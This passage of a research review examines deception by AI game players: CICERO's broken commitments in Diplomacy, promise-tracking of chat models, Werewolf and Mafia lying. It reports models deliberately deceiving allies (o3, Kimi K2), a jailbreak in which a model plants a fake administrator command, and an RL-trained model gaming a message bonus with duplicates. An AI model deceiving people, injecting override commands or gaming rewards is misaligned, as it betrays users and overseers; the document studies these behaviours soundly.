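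Another weakness of the defence is that it can explain any transcript. If CICERO's messages contradicted one another, a supporter could always say that its plan had changed between them. To test the defence, researchers would need the intent CICERO had stored when it wrote each promise. If that intent included the promised move, the promise was sincere at the time.

Some people thought the criticism of CICERO was overblown. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI*, a LessWrong post, compared its broken promises to the computer players in the strategy game Civilization, which sometimes attack after signing a peace treaty. The commenter thought that deception so far removed from real life hardly counts as deception. The comparison fits the attack on Russia better than the North Sea case, because a computer player in Civilization doesn't also write to a third player about what its victim believes.

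None of this shows how often CICERO deceived people. *AI Deception* reports "numerous examples" but doesn't count them or the promises CICERO kept. The authors were looking for violations, so the cases they chose are probably among the most striking. Their definition also requires deception to be systematic, which a few selected cases cannot show.

### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues designed their games to measure how often CICERO and people deceived each other. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, with copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Over 24 games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. Games typically lasted fourteen movement turns, each with ten minutes of negotiation. Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew they would face a bot.

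The researchers asked players to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. During the game, players also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as a truth or a lie. They could use the lie label for anything they felt was deceptive, including vague talk about the state of an alliance. The games produced 27,665 messages, of which CICERO sent 20,270.

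CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, partly because it held 59% of the seats, which would have given it about 14 wins if every seat had had the same chance. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, and this was true for all seven powers. The gap was tiny for Italy (4.1 centres against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

Human players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, about twice the 7.1% rate for messages from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, about 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and about 17% agreed that the AI players did.

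These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, because the players were bad at spotting lies. Human senders admitted to 45 lies among 2,276 messages to other people. The recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of those were among the 45 admitted lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have found about three.

The players may have had other reasons to distrust CICERO. They knew a bot was present and quickly learned to identify it. The researchers scored their guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of accusations that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.58 by the end of the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. CICERO also sometimes contradicted itself by mistake, which a player could easily take for lying.

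People were also readier to lie to CICERO than to each other. They admitted to 273 lies to CICERO, about 5.3% of their messages to it, and 45 lies to each other, about 2.0% of those messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the lies as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that people sent. Part of that sixfold difference arises because people wrote more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO strategically, because they believed that it did not hold grudges.

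CICERO could not label its own lies, so the team built a program to check both CICERO and the human players for broken promises. It extracts promised moves from messages and compares them with the sender's final orders.

Extracting the promises is the difficult part. The team used Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence's meaning as a structure of actions and participants. Annotators converted 8,878 utterances from earlier human games into this form, and the team trained a model to do the same with new messages. The model scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with the annotators, up from 22.8 before any training on Diplomacy.

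| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word to people in 0.76% of its messages, about half the rate at which people broke their word to each other. Yet players suspected CICERO twice as often as they suspected other people.

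The program makes many mistakes. To check it, experts read 4,792 messages and judged 28 deceptive. The program had flagged 39, including 20 of those 28. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.51, and its recall (the share of deceptive messages it found) was 0.71. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if an attack dislodged its unit. The program misclassified this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy didn't.

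If these errors were equally common for both kinds of sender, they wouldn't explain why CICERO's rate was lower. The program wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that the experts considered sound, or 0.4%. Subtracting that 0.4% from each rate and dividing by the recall gives about 0.5% for CICERO and 1.6% for people. But the error rates may well differ, because people often leave out details or answer a proposal with "Sure", and the program sometimes invented moves when it read such short answers. With only 53 and 35 detected cases from 24 games, the size of the difference is also quite uncertain.

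A more serious limitation is that the program detects only promises about specific moves and looks back only as far as the previous message. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which France and Germany exchanged about a dozen friendly messages, coordinated their moves and agreed to demilitarise their border, including the province of Ruhr. Germany then moved into Ruhr. The program cannot catch a deception that a player builds up over so many messages. It also misses false promises of alliance, such as the reply "Of course!" from a human playing Italy when CICERO offered to work together.

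This program would probably also have missed most of the cases in *AI Deception*. CICERO's agreement with Russia came earlier in the game, the demilitarised zone could easily have been too vague to detect, and the girlfriend message promised no move. The program might have caught the promise to support the North Sea, because it referred to a recognisable order. The measured rate therefore excludes much of the behaviour that Park's team found most troubling, whether by CICERO or by people.

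Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that people change their minds much as CICERO's developers say it does. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had marked 13 of them as something other than a lie. For example, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. The team thinks such players were honest when they wrote and decided to break their word later.

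### How a low rate fits with the betrayals

Even at a rate below 1%, CICERO could commit many betrayals because it sent so many messages. It sent 5,277 in Meta's league. At the 0.76% rate from the later games, it would have broken about 40 commitments there, or one per game. This is only a rough estimate because the conditions were different, but 40 would easily be enough for a team searching the transcripts to find several bad cases.

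The difference between CICERO and human players almost disappears if we count broken commitments per player instead of per message. In the 2024 games, CICERO had about 1.3 detected broken commitments per seat in each game, and people had about 1.4. CICERO's rate per message was lower because it sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for a person.

Many of those messages contained no promise. In the human games that the team annotated, about half of the utterances were not about moves. CICERO must therefore have broken more than 0.76% of its *promises*, though we cannot calculate the exact share from the published figures.

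A count of messages also doesn't measure how much damage each one did. Good human players save their lies for moments when one false reassurance can win the game, so we would expect a low rate of lying from a skilled deceiver as well as from an honest player. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how much CICERO gained from the promises it broke with how much it gained from those it kept.

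Meta's phrase "largely honest" is consistent with the message counts, at least for promises about the current turn. Park's phrase "master of deception" goes beyond his evidence, which doesn't show that CICERO deceived people more often or more successfully than ordinary players do.

### Did talking help CICERO win?

Deception is useful in Diplomacy only if it affects what other players do, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion. They counted persuasion as successful if a player's original plan lacked a move that another player suggested, but their final orders included it. Their program was better at detecting persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

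CICERO and people both tried to persuade others in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9%. This is evidence that CICERO was not especially good at influencing people. However, the players knew they were facing a bot and could often tell which players it controlled, so they may have given its suggestions less weight than the players in Meta's league did.

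The measure also misses the kind of influence that mattered in the North Sea. CICERO's promise would have worked if England had kept to its existing plan and not strengthened its defences. Since England's orders would not have changed, the program would have recorded no persuasion. A player that is poor at getting others to adopt new moves can still be good at giving them a false sense of security.

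In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how much messages helped CICERO when it played against itself. In each of 180 games, three copies of CICERO could send messages to each other and four played without any. In a third of the games the messages were ordinary English, in another third only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest CICERO's messages were replaced with random ones from old Diplomacy games.

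The researchers estimated how the type of message and the choice of country affected how many supply centres a player held at the end. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6), while the best type of message added only 0.2 compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). The choice of country mattered about 14 times as much, but that ratio is very imprecise because the best messages may have added nothing or almost a full centre.

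This makes it less likely that CICERO won mainly through deception. According to the New York Post, Park said that CICERO got ahead by lying. If sensible messages brought it hardly any more centres than random ones, false messages probably didn't bring it many either. But copies of CICERO are unusual opponents, because they weigh every promise against the interests of the player who made it, while a person might trust a friendly neighbour. A better test would be to limit how CICERO communicates in games against people, as the researchers proposed.

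### A detector built from CICERO's value model

In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan and colleagues used CICERO's value model to detect lies. Their system, CTRL-D, looks for proposals that sound too good to be true. It estimates how much the recipient would gain if the offer were honest and lose if it weren't, and how much the proposer would gain from a betrayal.

Suppose player j makes a proposal to player i. Let â_i be the move that j wants i to make, and â_j the move that j promises in return. Without hats, a_i is what i would otherwise have done and a_j is what j might do instead of keeping the promise. The value model gives the expected scores u_i and u_j for any combination of moves. CTRL-D then calculates three quantities:

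Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

For example, Germany might ask England to send its fleet from Norway to St Petersburg, and promise to move its own fleet to Sweden. Suppose England's expected score is 0.15 if it ignores the suggestion and Germany goes to Sweden anyway, and 0.18 if both players follow the deal. The bait is the difference, 0.03. If England leaves and Germany takes Norway instead, England's expected score drops from 0.18 to 0.10, so the switch is 0.08. If attacking Norway gives Germany 0.15 when England stays and 0.21 when England has left, the edge is 0.06. All three are positive, so England has good reason to be careful.

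CTRL-D feeds these numbers and a representation of the message's text from BERT, an older language model, into a small neural network. The researchers trained the network on messages from the twelve human games in which players had labelled their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, including 80 lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
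| CTRL-D with proposals extracted by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the proposal with CICERO's predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network trained on the same games | 0.263 | 0.171 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed another 61 lies. Of the lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the system could turn into moves and were lies of other kinds, such as false excuses or pretended loyalty. The researchers say they wanted to catch as many lies as possible and give players a reason to stop and think. Instead, the system raises few alarms, which players can take seriously, but the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that a message is honest.

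The Llama model flagged 45.5% of all messages when the researchers asked it directly. Its precision was 0.095, hardly better than flagging messages at random, since 8% of the test messages were lies. The model often treated any difference between a proposal and CICERO's predicted moves as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy position usually allows many reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024, so its failure is weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

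The researchers also ran CTRL-D on messages from Meta's larger collection, which includes games between people and CICERO. It flagged 1.4% of them. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' orders and agreed that 72.7% were deceptive. The version of the Llama method that compared proposals with predicted moves flagged 6.6% of the messages, and reviewers agreed that 28.2% of those were deceptive. Nobody had labelled the lies in this collection, so the researchers could not calculate how many CTRL-D missed. They did not report separate results for CICERO's messages, so the test doesn't provide another estimate of how often CICERO deceived people.

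CTRL-D's only false alarm in the first test came when Germany kept a promise that it could have gained from breaking. Germany had encouraged Russia to move into Galicia and promised not to interfere. The value model can estimate when a betrayal would benefit a player, but not whether the player will go through with it.

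## General-purpose language models playing Diplomacy

Meta built CICERO specifically for Diplomacy, but by 2025 ordinary chat models could play the full-press game without special training. They had no honesty system like CICERO's. A chat model both chooses its moves and writes its messages, and nothing checks that the two match, so its honesty depends on its general training and the instructions for the game. Researchers can read its private notes and compare different models by having them play the same country.

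*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy and tested it on models from that year. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could finish a game for about $1. All the players were programs, so the study did not test how these models would have done against people.

### How the harness works

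At the start of each turn, the harness converts the board into text. For each of a model's units, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres the model doesn't control. The model also receives recent orders, its current goals, entries from its private diary and a label for its relationship with every other power (Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally).

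The models then negotiate for three rounds. In each round they all write at the same time, privately or to everyone. Afterwards, each model summarises the talks in its diary, updates its relationship labels and writes down its plans for the turn. It is instructed to include any moves it has agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them". It is also told that it will not see the full negotiations when it chooses its orders, so it has to record what matters there.

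Finally, the models submit their orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or sends an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails, the unit stays where it is.

In the main benchmark, the model being tested always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other six powers. Each model was tested in 20 games, which ended by game year 1925 at the latest. Keeping the country and opponents fixed makes the comparison fairer, but the results only show how a model treats six usually weaker opponents when it plays from France's corner of the board.

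The score for a game is

year survived to + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, if the model won)

The published scores seem to count years from 1900. France would then score 39 if it survived to 1925 with 14 centres, and 48 if it won in 1920 with 18. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 averaged 40.6, and the weakest model averaged 29.4.

The standard instructions did not mention lying, but they gave each model the goal of world domination and told it to expand aggressively. The models were very sensitive to wording. In a separate test by Duffy and colleagues, increasingly aggressive instructions cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds from 58.9% to 24.1%. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. Wording could plausibly have a large effect on how often models break promises too.

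### The promise tracker

Duffy and colleagues measured how often four of the models kept their word in eight games per model. They used two instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as judges.

The first judge looks for promises in France's messages. It counts explicit commitments ("I will..."), implicit agreements ("Let's...") and conditional offers as promises. It sorts each promise into one of four types and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. If it finds several possible promises, the one with the highest score is treated as the model's promise.

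The second judge compares that promise with the orders France submits next. It counts a promise as broken if France attacks a power it promised not to attack, helps another power do so, or fails to do something it promised.

If France writes to Germany, "I will support your army into Belgium," the first judge should record a support promise. If France's army in Picardy then holds instead of supporting the German army, the second judge should mark the promise as broken.

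By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence (non-aggression or protection) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
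| Offence (joining an attack) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (helping another player's unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Three of the four models broke support promises most often, while the fourth, Mistral-Small, broke offensive promises slightly more often. Duffy and colleagues, who call these figures betrayal rates, suggest that the models have an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", making promises that are easy to keep and breaking the ones that would limit their freedom most.

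### Were the broken promises betrayals?

The rates for support promises may be high simply because support orders are difficult to write. The harness lists the moves a model's units can make and the ways they can support each other, but not the ways they can support another power's units. The instructions tell the model to work those out for itself. In the example above, France might try to keep its promise to Germany, write an invalid order and end up holding. The tracker would count this as a betrayal.

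Between 6% and 14% of orders in the benchmark were invalid, depending on the model. These errors were probably more common in support orders, because Duffy and colleagues report that models without special training often got those wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, they would explain only a small part of a 70% failure rate. The models also held too often. Under the basic instructions, more than half of Mistral-Small's orders were holds, so it probably broke many support promises by holding instead.

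Broken neutrality promises are better evidence than broken offensive promises that a model is willing to break its word. France can keep a neutrality promise by doing nothing, and an order that fails and becomes a hold usually helps it do so. To break the promise, France normally has to order a move against the other player. Kimi K2 broke 29.9% of its neutrality promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10.4%, but they broke offensive promises at nearly the same rate.

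Part of the overall gap between these two models arises because almost half of Kimi K2's promises were offensive, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But if Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them. So Kimi K2 was probably less reliable in these games, though eight games per model is a small sample.

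Agents in a sustainability game also made many false statements of intent but relatively few surprise attacks. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what these agents said they would do next with what they did. Without explicit permission to lie, 44% of their statements were false, and with permission 65% were. Most of the false statements were threats that the agents didn't carry out or announcements that named the wrong target for an attack. Permission had little effect on how often agents promised peace and then attacked.

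The judges add another source of error. To test their reliability, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o assess 50 messages at three different settings for how random its answers are. The judgements agreed 84% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5. It is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 0.84 and a κ of 0.5 imply a chance agreement of 0.68, which means the judges achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. The judgments also came from a single model, so their agreement doesn't show that a human expert would have agreed with them.

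The tracker also checks only the next set of orders, so it can miss a later betrayal. It would probably have missed the clearest case that Duffy and colleagues describe. In autumn 1906, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies or face war, and offered "peace with a secure Italian boot" if Italy complied. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded in spring 1908. Unless France had repeated its promise just before the attack, the tracker would have had no promise to compare with the invasion.

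In its diary from the time of the invasion, Kimi K2 wrote that its army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would prepare for further expansion. The entry shows that the attack was deliberate, but not that Kimi K2 was already planning it when it offered peace in 1906.

The diaries could help answer that question, because each model had to write down whether it intended to keep its agreements. They could also help distinguish premeditated deception from a sincere promise that failed because of an invalid order. The tracker treats these two cases alike because it compares only messages and orders.

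Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, made this comparison in six simpler games, each repeated for ten rounds. Their agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. This makes it more plausible that many broken promises in Diplomacy are premeditated too. But we can't assume that the 90% figure carries over, because the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

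### Why these rates can't be compared with CICERO's

CICERO broke detected commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while these models broke 35% to 51% of their promises. These rates can't be compared directly, because CICERO's is a share of all its messages, including the many that contained no promise. If a player sends 100 messages and breaks two of its five promises, it has broken 40% of its promises but has done so in only 2% of its messages.

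The two methods also count different things as promises. The program that checked CICERO looked for agreements about specific moves, while GPT-4o also counted vague proposals beginning with "Let's". CICERO's figure comes from games against people who knew they were facing a bot, while the chat models played against copies of a small model. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by running the GPT-4o tracker on CICERO's published transcripts.

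One model might break more promises than another just because it had more chances to gain by doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) argues that overall lying rates don't allow meaningful comparisons between games or models. It uses one-round games small enough to list every opportunity to break a promise and work out who would benefit. Nobody can make such a list for a whole game of Diplomacy, but a value model like CICERO's could give a rough estimate of what each betrayal was worth.

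### Lies, apologies and arguments

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether lying helps a model win over its enemies. They set up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. One of three models played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played the other powers. Turkey had a single negotiation phase to improve its relationships, and the researchers told it which method to use. They ran 20 trials of each method and counted a success when another power changed its label for Turkey from Enemy to anything better.

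Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lying and sincere apology did much better than reasoned argument, appeals to empathy and appeals to fairness. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) report that the confidence intervals for those last three methods included zero.

The remaining method was a jailbreak, a message written to make a model ignore its normal instructions. Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey it and answer, "Yes, my liege." The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time, about as often as the best of the other methods, and improved the labels by more than twice as much. Lies succeeded only 11% of the time, so apologies probably worked better than lies overall.

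The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a model needs to lie to win over its enemies. It also isn't a clean comparison of honesty and dishonesty, because the researchers told the model playing Turkey to apologise sincerely, and an apology written on instruction may itself be insincere.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect without the jailbreak. The models were instructed to lie, so these results measure their capability to deceive rather than their propensity. The results also track labels rather than moves, and a power that changes its label for Turkey from Enemy to Unfriendly might still attack Turkey on the next turn.

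### o3's good relations

In the main benchmark, other powers usually became less friendly to a player as it gained territory. o3 was an exception. It typically built a large army, yet the other powers rated it more favourably than they rated most models with armies of the same size. Kimi K2 scored almost as well but had worse relations with the other powers.

Duffy and colleagues thought good relations with allies might have hurt o3's results by making it reluctant to attack them. To test this, they ran the benchmark without messages, and o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (p = 0.79) when the models could talk. This fits their idea but is weak evidence for it. The lead grew by about 2.5 points, but the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for that change, so it could easily be due to chance.

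The labels don't distinguish good relations built on honest dealing from those built on skilful deception. They were also assigned by copies of Devstral-Small, which may not have been good at noticing when o3 had broken its word. Stronger models privately labelled the other powers as enemies more often, while those powers remained closer to neutral about them. This gap looks more like deception, since a model that hides its hostility would produce it, but so would a model that says little and has inattentive neighbours.

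### The public AI Diplomacy matches

o3 already had a reputation for deception from public matches that the media company Every streamed in June 2025. Alex Duffy, the first author of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built the project while working there. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 competing models, seven of which played in each game. Each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) describes dozens of games, some of which lasted 36 hours. In one, o3, playing Italy, told Germany (Gemini 2.5 Pro) that they were allies while secretly working to defeat it. According to Every, o3 maintained different false stories with different players for more than 40 game years. Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat.

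Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", reports that o3 won most of 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro won one. o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". In another game, it used the prospect of a four-way draw to persuade Claude to abandon an alliance with Gemini, then eliminated Claude and won.

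The diary entry is good evidence that o3 deliberately deceived another player at least once. It is better evidence of intent than the promise tracker's percentages. But the accounts don't include how many promises o3 made or kept, and the organisers picked out the most dramatic moments. The number of wins doesn't show how often o3 deceived other players either, since it may have won mainly through better tactics.

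The later benchmark gives a little support to the claim that Claude behaves differently. Most models labelled the other powers as enemies as they gained supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception. This suggests a more cooperative attitude, though it isn't evidence that Claude kept its promises. Duffy and colleagues ran their promise tracker on Kimi K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small, so there are no published rates from it for o3 and Claude, the models with the strongest reputations for deceit and honesty respectively.

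The organisers also had a commercial interest in the project. In October 2025, Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* announced that Duffy would run a new company, Good Start Labs, to produce training data from games for AI companies. Counts therefore deserve more weight than highlights, though the commercial interest is no reason to doubt the transcripts.

### How people and models negotiate

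*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models write to other players, using eight categories: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages in about 4,000 human games.

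All eight tactics correlated with larger gains in supply centres over the year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest and don't show that the messages caused the gains, because a player with good prospects may have more to talk about.

The researchers then gave three small open models 1,000 negotiations from human games and had each model write one reply per negotiation. The models used a different mix of tactics from people. All three were especially poor at matching how people reassured others and expressed personal thoughts. Training the models on 18,420 human messages brought them closer to the human mix, but the gaps for those two tactics largely remained.

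None of the eight categories is deception. If France tells Germany that its border is safe, the message counts as reassurance whether or not France is about to attack. The study therefore doesn't show whether models deceive more or less than people do. The models also didn't play any games, so there were no later orders to compare their messages with.

The training method could encourage deception. Li and colleagues trained the models on messages from phases in which the sender gained supply centres. Some of those gains probably came from betrayals, so the data may include false reassurances that worked. CICERO's developers had to guard against the same problem. Li and colleagues didn't test whether their training made the models less honest.

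### Training a chat model to win

By 2026, researchers were also training general-purpose models on Diplomacy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that played with the harness and was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The model gained or lost one point for each supply centre it won or lost, with small bonuses for holding extra centres and sending messages. It received no reward for honesty and no direct penalty for breaking promises.

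This looks like a setting where a model might learn to deceive. To see how its behaviour changed, the researchers ran game transcripts through another model, Google's Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features that became more or less common during training. One corresponded to "proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression against same powers".

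The researchers then tested whether this description helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. The model saw two short excerpts, one from each stage, and guessed which came later. Its accuracy was 26.7 percentage points higher with the description than without it, but the p-value was 0.653, so the difference could easily be chance. The study therefore provides no good evidence that training made secret aggression more or less common.

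It also isn't good evidence that training had no such effect. Each excerpt was only 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), so it might include a friendly proposal but not the private plan that made it deceptive. The games also lasted only ten phases, which left little time for a long false alliance. A better test would check each promise against the model's private reasoning and its orders, then compare the rates of deception before and after training.

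Training taught the model to exploit the bonus for messages. Late in training, it sent more duplicate messages, each of which earned 0.02 points, and began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A model that pads its conversations this way would appear more honest on any measure that divides broken promises by the number of messages.

Newer models have also played Diplomacy. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated table, lists scores of 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, 58% for o3 and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5. It does not include a measure of deception.

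*Age of LLM* (2026) looks for deception in a war game other than Diplomacy, in which two players can each see only part of the map. The best model, GPT-5.5, lost none of its seven matches. Across all models, 28% of the messages that losing players sent near the end of a match were threats they could not carry out. Players announced 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of the tanks. They may have been concealing the silos, but they may also have forgotten to mention them or had more pressing things to discuss on those turns.

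## Language models as the hidden killers in Werewolf and Mafia

A werewolf who tells the village the truth loses, whereas a Diplomacy player can do well by keeping its word. Werewolf and Mafia therefore test how well a model can deceive rather than how inclined it is to do so. It is hard to tell from a game's result whether the wolves lied well or the village played badly.

### What a werewolf has to do

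Game Arena, a platform on Google's Kaggle site where models compete in games, uses a fairly typical version of Werewolf (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). The game has eight players: two werewolves who know each other, a Seer, a Doctor and four plain villagers. Each night the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the wolves choose a victim. In the morning a moderator announces who has died and what role they had. The survivors debate for up to two rounds, then vote openly, one after another. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns their role. The village wins by removing both wolves, and the wolves win once they are half of the remaining players.

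A wolf has to claim some role, and plain villager is the safest because it requires no special knowledge, but a wolf in trouble may need a bolder claim. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a six-player benchmark that includes a Witch, who has one potion to save a player and one to kill. In one game, Kimi K2 played a wolf called Hugo and said publicly that the wolves had attacked Alice. Nobody had died that night, so only the wolves and the Witch could have known about the attack. When Alice pointed this out, Hugo claimed to be the Witch and to have saved her.

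Kimi K2's private reasoning shows this lie was deliberate. The model wrote that the real Witch might stay silent to avoid exposure, and that if she did speak up, it could accuse her of trying to eliminate Hugo to save herself. The claim delayed Hugo's elimination, but the real Witch eventually killed Hugo with her potion.

A wolf can also claim a role that another player has already claimed. In one game, xAI's Grok 4 was playing a wolf called Bob when the real Seer identified him as a wolf. Bob replied that he was the true Seer and had found his accuser to be a werewolf. The other wolf supported him, and the one remaining villager voted with them against the real Seer.

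A wolf must also explain its votes, which makes defending a partner risky. In another game, two Grok 4 wolves defended each other so promptly that a village of Qwen3 models noticed. One villager called their votes for mayor "a closed loop". The village voted out one wolf, and the Witch poisoned the other.

A later version of Kimi K2 often joined the votes against its own partner instead. The wolves lose half their team this way, but the survivor's voting record looks like a villager's.

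Grok 4 Fast, another xAI model, mostly avoided bold claims and repeated suspicions that other players had already raised. Foaster gives it an Elo rating of 1242 as a wolf, compared with 1168 for the first Kimi K2 and 1134 for Grok 4. This fits Brand's proof that the best mafioso in a small, idealised game behaves just like a villager. The evidence is weak, though, because the 74-point gap between Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2 corresponds to an expected score of only about 0.6, and each pair of models played just ten matches in the benchmark's first round.

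### The first agents

In *Hoodwinked* (2023), Aidan O'Gara had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a text game based on Mafia and Among Us. The players search a house for a key while one of them kills the others, and after each murder the survivors discuss it and vote to banish someone. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. The results were early evidence that a language model could avoid being voted out by what it said in discussion, though the killer in this game had no partner to protect.

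In 2023, Xu and colleagues combined a language model with reinforcement learning to play Werewolf. The language model reasoned about the other players and proposed several possible actions, and a separately trained policy chose one of them. They did this to correct the language model's tendency to favour certain actions whatever the situation.

Later work has overtaken both. Much stronger models now play these games, and researchers can train the language model itself on the results, which changes what it says as well as which option it picks.

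### Mini-Mafia

So much happens in a full game of Werewolf that it is difficult to tell which player's skill decided the result. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) makes this easier by reducing Mafia to a single conversation. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a random villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso.

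That leaves three players. The detective knows who the mafioso is, while the surviving villager knows nothing about the other two. Each player sends two public messages of up to 200 characters, in random order, and then all three vote in secret. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the villager decides the game. The mafioso has to deceive the villager, the detective has to convincingly disclose what it knows, and the villager has to detect who is lying.

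Costa and Vicente give every model a score for each of these skills. If p is the probability that the mafioso wins, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing and v is the villager's skill at detecting. They chose the simplest formula that meets three conditions: only the difference between m and d matters, the odds are even if m and d are equal, and the odds are also even if v is zero, because the villager then votes at random.

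For example, when the detective's score is one point higher than the mafioso's, the mafioso wins 50% of the time if v is 0, 27% if v is 1, and 12% if v is 2. The scale is arbitrary, so Costa and Vicente set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1.

The study tested ten models in 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations. The table shows each model's win rate in each role over 500 games, with five models taking turns in the other two seats.

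| Model | Won as mafioso | Won as villager | Won as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
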